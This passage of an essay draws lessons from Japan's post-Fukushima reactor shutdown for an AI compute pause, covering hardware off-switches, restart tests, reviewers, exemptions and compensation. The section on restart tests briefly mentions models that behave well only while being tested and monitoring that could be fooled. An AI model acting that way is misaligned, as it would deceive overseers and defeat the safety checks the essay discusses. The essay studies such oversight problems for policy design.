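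The public would hardly miss other uses. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably does not go to the most advanced models. Meta, for example, uses some of its chips to rank advertisements. Idling those chips could cost Meta a lot of money, but the public would lose much less, since advertisers could reach people in cruder ways. The owner's lost revenue therefore probably overstates society's loss for advertising, though it could greatly understate it for a hospital.

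A pause would also affect households through the wider economy. Investment in data centers, computing hardware and networks made up 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and companies would probably cancel much of it if they could not use what it paid for. Share prices would fall too. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value, according to Morningstar. The Bank of England found little effect on other markets, but warned that a more severe shock could make investors sell government bonds as well.

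Electricity bills, however, would probably fall, because idle data centers would leave more power for everyone else.

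## What Japan's experience suggests for the rules of an AI pause

An inspection rule stopped Japan's reactors without any plan for a shutdown, and officials worked out afterward how to restart them. Governments that want the option of an AI pause could settle the rules in advance, including how fast data centers would stop, what would let them restart, who could object and who would be exempt. Several authors have compared AI with nuclear power, but apparently none has drawn rules for a pause from Japan's shutdown, so the lessons for AI are mostly inferences.

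*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has established rules and a process for reviewing models. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

| | What stops | Planned length | What ends the stop |
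|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, from 2011 | Reactors, one by one | None | Separate approvals for each reactor |
| Buterin's plan | 90–99% of computing, all at once | One to two years | Signatures from all three bodies |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Development of advanced AI | None | Rules and reviews from a new agency |

### Stopping by default

Buterin's rule would require three bodies to sign off every week, which would make stopping the default, as Japan's inspection rule did. A government could not prevent a stop just by failing to decide.

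The chips could also stop by accident. Suppose each body had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to sign in any given week, perhaps because of a cyberattack or a strike. With 156 signatures needed a year, the annual chance of at least one accidental worldwide shutdown would be about 14%. If any two signatures were enough, that chance would fall to about 1 in 6,400, but a single worried body could no longer stop the chips. Letting chips run for a second week after a missed signature would also prevent most accidents, but it would delay a shutdown in an emergency.

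*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a chip could check whether it has permission to run. The chip generates a new random number, and the licensing authority signs a license for that number with a secret key. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key built into its circuits. The numbers are so long that an old license has practically no chance of working again. But most mechanisms for enforcing limits through hardware are still policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build, according to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026).

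It would also take years to replace the chips already in use. Going by Zeoli's estimate of chip ages during a boom, only about 61% of chips would have switches two years after manufacturers began fitting them to every new one. That is well short of the 90% cut Buterin wants, although newer chips would do more than their share of the computing. Until enough chips had switches, a pause would depend on governments deciding to use orders and inspections.

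### How fast to stop

Japan's reactors shut down over 14 months, which gave utilities time to find fuel and customers time to cut their power use. An AI pause in an emergency could not take that long. The chips in Buterin's proposal would all stop within a week, about as long as Chubu needed to shut down the Hamaoka plant alone.

The right speed depends partly on whether a dangerous model already exists. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Barnett would therefore restrict large training runs before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, and let existing models keep running. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to monitor the small clusters that could run it. Deleting it might not reassure anyone, because a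 country could not easily prove that it had destroyed every copy.

Pausing AI only after a disaster, as Japan did with nuclear power, would be more expensive than pausing earlier, because the pause would have to cover many more machines and users.

A pause could also come in steps. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and would disrupt other work on the same system. It recommends chips that normally run AI at full speed but can slow it down when necessary. With such chips, regulators could start with a partial slowdown and increase it as users found alternatives.

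Governments would still need to know who depends on AI. A one-day drill would reveal many of these users before a pause. If the drill idled 30 GW of AI servers, their owners would lose about $0.8 billion in rent, at $10 billion a year per gigawatt.

### What a restart test could measure

Japan had no credible restart test when its reactors stopped, and it took more than two years to bring one into force. Sanders and Casar's bill would repeat this problem by starting the pause before there is an agency to end it. If anyone knew what the test should require, this would be the easiest of Japan's mistakes to avoid, because lawmakers could write the test before the pause began.

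An AI test could examine three things:

- **What the chips are running.** Inspectors or the hardware itself could check that a data center runs only approved models. Barnett treats this as feasible, though someone might find ways to fool the monitoring.
- **What a model can do.** The bill would ban systems with certain "precursor" abilities, which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. Testers can look for these, but they may miss some.
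- **Whether a model would misuse its abilities.** Supporters of a pause worry most about this, and it is the hardest to test. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only until the test is over.

Inspectors could see much of what Japan's rules required, such as walls and generators, but the fraud at Hamaoka involved calculations. AI reviewers would have few physical safeguards to inspect and would depend mostly on calculations and test results.

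It may therefore make sense to restart in stages. Data centers could first run models that were already in wide use before the pause, while training stayed off until better tests existed. Japan did something similar when it let the Ohi plant run under provisional standards. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, proposes enforcing this distinction in hardware. He wants chipmakers to stop producing chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models.

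A staged restart works only if the older models are safe enough. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay, doubts that they are. It proposes setting the limit by how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones. The idea comes from the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the essay proposes an estimated two to three years, so that even a badly mistaken estimate would leave time to catch a cheater. It estimates that AI that can fully improve itself is only one to two years away, and therefore proposes destroying some of the most capable existing models.

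Regulators could raise this limit or lower it, for instance if someone leaked a more efficient training method. But they would have to forecast AI progress to set it, and forecasters disagree widely. A developer could dispute every estimate, much as Japan's utilities disputed earthquake risks with the NRA.

### Reviewers and vetoes

AI reviewers could face a queue like the NRA's. One approval could cover every copy of a model, whereas each reactor needs its own review because it stands on different ground. But developers replace their models far more often than utilities replace reactors. According to Roll Call, the bill would require companies to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it. If the agency had to decide at both stages, ten developers each producing three models a year would need 60 decisions a year. The NRA has made 19 final decisions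 on the basic design of existing reactors in 13 years.

Staffing the regulator would also be difficult. A rule like Japan's against appointing commissioners straight from the industry would exclude many of the people who understand the newest models. A pause would put some of them out of work, but the regulator could hire them as reviewers only if it already had the money and authority. Governments would do better to recruit reviewers before a pause.

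The number of reviewers who must agree matters as much as the total number of reviewers. Suppose each of Buterin's three bodies were 90% likely to approve a restart, independently of the others. The chance that all three would approve is 73%, while the chance that at least two would is 97%. The gap would be smaller if the bodies tended to agree. One compromise would let any single body start a short pause but require two to prolong it.

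American towns might seek the kind of influence over restarts that Japanese governors had. Krueger reports that 40 of 41 data center ballot measures went against the industry in November 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants AI developers to learn from the nuclear industry, notes that a data center may serve the whole world while one town bears the traffic and the demand for water and power. It recommends being open with residents from the start.

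Towns have good reasons to bargain over water and noise, but these issues have little to do with whether an AI model is safe. A pause law could keep existing local permits valid while the machines are off. Otherwise a two-year pause could end with hundreds of separate negotiations.

### An end date or a condition

Japan took 53 months to restart its first reactor under the new rules. If it had promised in March 2011 to stop for only two years, it would have had to restart under discredited standards or break its promise. But a pause that ends only when a condition is met, with no deadline for meeting it, could go on indefinitely if the people responsible never finish.

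A pause could combine an expiry date with a restart test. It might end after two years unless a majority of the responsible bodies voted to renew it, for at most six months at a time. Those bodies would have to publish the test within the first year. Someone would then have to defend each extension, which was never required in Japan.

A short limit also suits AI because a cut in computing becomes less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by 3 to 60 times a year. At a constant rate of progress, Buterin's cut would wear off as follows:

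| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to offset a 90% cut | Time to offset a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers need computing to test their ideas. But Barnett concludes that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Japan didn't have this problem, because publishing a paper couldn't make an idle reactor dangerous.

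Some people fear that AI would leap ahead when a pause ends, because chips would have improved in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for past cases in several hundred graphs of technological progress. It found only one in which an outside event paused progress and faster growth followed. Land speed records stalled during the Second World War and jumped in the 1960s, when jet engines became available for cars. Japan's reactors showed no such leap, since they came back slowly and with the same capacity as before. That is weak evidence about AI, because an owner can fill an old data center with new chips but cannot put a new reactor inside an old one.

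Catching up quickly might reduce some of the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that faces some risk every month from its current AI system. A pause adds months of this risk, but growth in computing lets the developer pass through later, more dangerous stages faster. In the paper's main example, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to total risk exposure but removes 0.201. The benefit shrinks the later the pause begins, and a pause that begins after about month 13 increases total exposure. This assumes that danger rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. If it rises more steeply, catching up could add risk. A pause that switched most machines off should add less risk while it lasted, because the existing system would hardly run.

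### Exemptions and rival countries

No country could gain an advantage over Japan by secretly running more reactors, but AI developers and governments fear losing to rivals. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports a pause in advanced AI development only if it is global, verifiable and includes China. President Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar's bill would impose a pause at home and direct the government to seek agreements abroad, but Casar acknowledged that some people object to pausing at home without such agreements.

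*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country that is six months ahead of its rival. If the leader pauses alone, the rival overtakes it after about 12 months. The rival's speed was chosen to produce that result, so the figure is an illustration rather than an estimate. Still, the model suggests that a country could pause alone for a few months without losing its lead, but not for the two years of Buterin's longer proposed pause.

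Countries would therefore need to check on each other. Barnett describes a simple method of last resort, in which countries switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. A complete stop costs more than a ban on training, but it is easier to verify because inspectors would only have to confirm that a chip was off, rather than find out what it was calculating.

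Finding the chips would be harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says new production is fairly easy to watch, because only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. It also considers secret factories for leading AI chips infeasible today. Krueger says governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. But the missing 0.1% would be 10,000 chips out of every 10 million, the low end of what Barnett says it takes to train a leading model. The missing chips would matter much less if they were scattered among many owners than if one government had hidden them together.

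Military data centers are an obvious place to hide exemptions. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures would prevent this, but they would also make it impossible to exempt hospitals. A hospital would need to keep a small backup system on ordinary computers, which the plan would not restrict. Each license in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is tied to a random number from a particular part of a chip, so the authority could let a hospital's machines run and stop the rest, but it could exempt an army just as easily. If countries don't trust each other enough to police exemptions, Buterin's system is probably better, with backup computers for hospitals bought in advance.

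### Germany's permanent exit

After Fukushima, Germany suspended its oldest reactors for what was supposed to be three months, then chose to leave nuclear power altogether. A law made the closure of eight reactors permanent and required the other nine to close by 2022, according to Enerdata's *Germany will pay €2.4bn in compensation for early closure of nuclear plants*. The last three closed in April 2023.

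Because the government had acted by law, the owners had something to challenge in court. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the exit was legal but called for compensation, Chambers reports. In 2020, the court found that the government's first attempt to provide it fell short. In March 2021, the government agreed to pay €2.428 billion, or about $2.9 billion:

| Company | Compensation (€ million) |
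|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 |
| RWE | 880 |
| EnBW | 80 |
| E.ON | 42.5 |
| Sum | 2,427.5 |

The published total is therefore correct after rounding. The money compensated the companies for electricity they could no longer generate and investments the exit had made worthless, according to DW. In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration case, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

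Japan's utilities got no comparable settlement. They kept the hope of restarting, and customers eventually paid much of the cost. Germany's reactor owners waited ten years for their money but knew much sooner that their reactors would close and could plan for it. Germany is a better model for deciding who pays for a temporary AI pause than for deciding how long it should last.

Compensation would cost much more for AI. Germany's whole settlement would replace the rent from 1 GW of AI servers for only two to four months. Governments probably could not afford to compensate everyone in full, but they could reduce later claims by announcing the rules early. Some of the German compensation was for investments companies made after the government extended the lives of their reactors in 2010, only months before it reversed that decision. Most accelerators last a few years, so if a law set the rules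 well before a pause, most owners would have bought theirs knowing the risk.

### Two readings of the Japanese shutdown

Supporters of an AI pause could cite Japan as proof that a rich democracy can survive idling a major industry. Losing its reactors did not cause economic collapse or permanent blackouts. AI should in some ways be easier to give up, because most companies did without it until a few years ago. Krueger argues that AI development is an investment in physical devices that governments can control, and that it "isn't a force of nature".

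This reading is right about what is possible, but it depends on Japan having had spare power plants and access to imported fuel. Even with these substitutes, the shutdown was expensive and probably deadly. A worldwide AI pause would leave users with fewer substitutes, and pausing would get harder each year as companies dismissed the people who could do the work without AI. Barnett lists society's dependence on AI among the developments that would be difficult to reverse.

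Opponents could answer that temporary stops become indefinite. Most of Japan's reactors are still off, and Germany's three-month shutdown became permanent. AI Impacts argues that this is normal, because the coalition that won a ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry has less money to fight it. Rules also tend to be stricter after a ban than before it. Scientists suspended certain genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and agreed on guidelines the next year, and the field has remained more regulated than it was before. That example also shows that a pause can end quickly when a small group of experts can write the rules.

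Alex Pfeiffer, a former aide to President Trump, makes a similar argument from American history in the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026). US utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1974, but orders had stopped by the end of the decade. Suppliers and skilled workers moved on, and when the country tried to build again in Georgia, the project ran years late and billions of dollars over budget. Losing skills is a danger, and Japan has seen some of it. But by Pfeiffer's own dates, the last order came in 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident, and no national moratorium had stopped utilities from ordering more. The example shows what happens when an industry stops building for any reason, so it applies better to a long construction ban than to a short pause in using existing machines.

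Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, object to any pause in computing. They argue that developers make AI safer by releasing it and fixing what goes wrong, and that a pause would stop this learning. They also note that more than 31,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but nobody paused and the predicted catastrophe did not come. They add that in three years nobody, including the signatories, has proposed a workable system of rules that could be set up during a pause.

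Their point about learning has some support in Japan, where later restarts benefited from crews who could train at running plants. The argument that no catastrophe has happened is much weaker. Japanese utilities ran reactors for decades before Fukushima, so three years without a catastrophe would have been little evidence that the reactors were safe. The complaint about missing rules is unfair, since several recent proposals are quite detailed, but none of them has a restart test that measures whether an advanced model is safe.

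Some critics on the left oppose construction moratoriums for a different reason. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues that they would probably worsen the concentration of wealth they are meant to prevent. That is plausible if existing data centers keep running, since their owners would face fewer new competitors. The argument applies less to Buterin's plan, which would also stop existing machines.

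Governments can best answer the fear of an endless pause by designing it to be reversible. Japan began its shutdown without an end date, a restart test, enough reviewers or clear limits on who could object, and an AI pause could have all four. But no government can bind a later one, and Japan's policy changed direction twice while the reactors were idle.

Not all supporters of a pause want it to end quickly. Krueger calls for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium". People who share that aim may see a pause that outlasts its schedule as a success, which gives AI companies a reason to resist even a short one.
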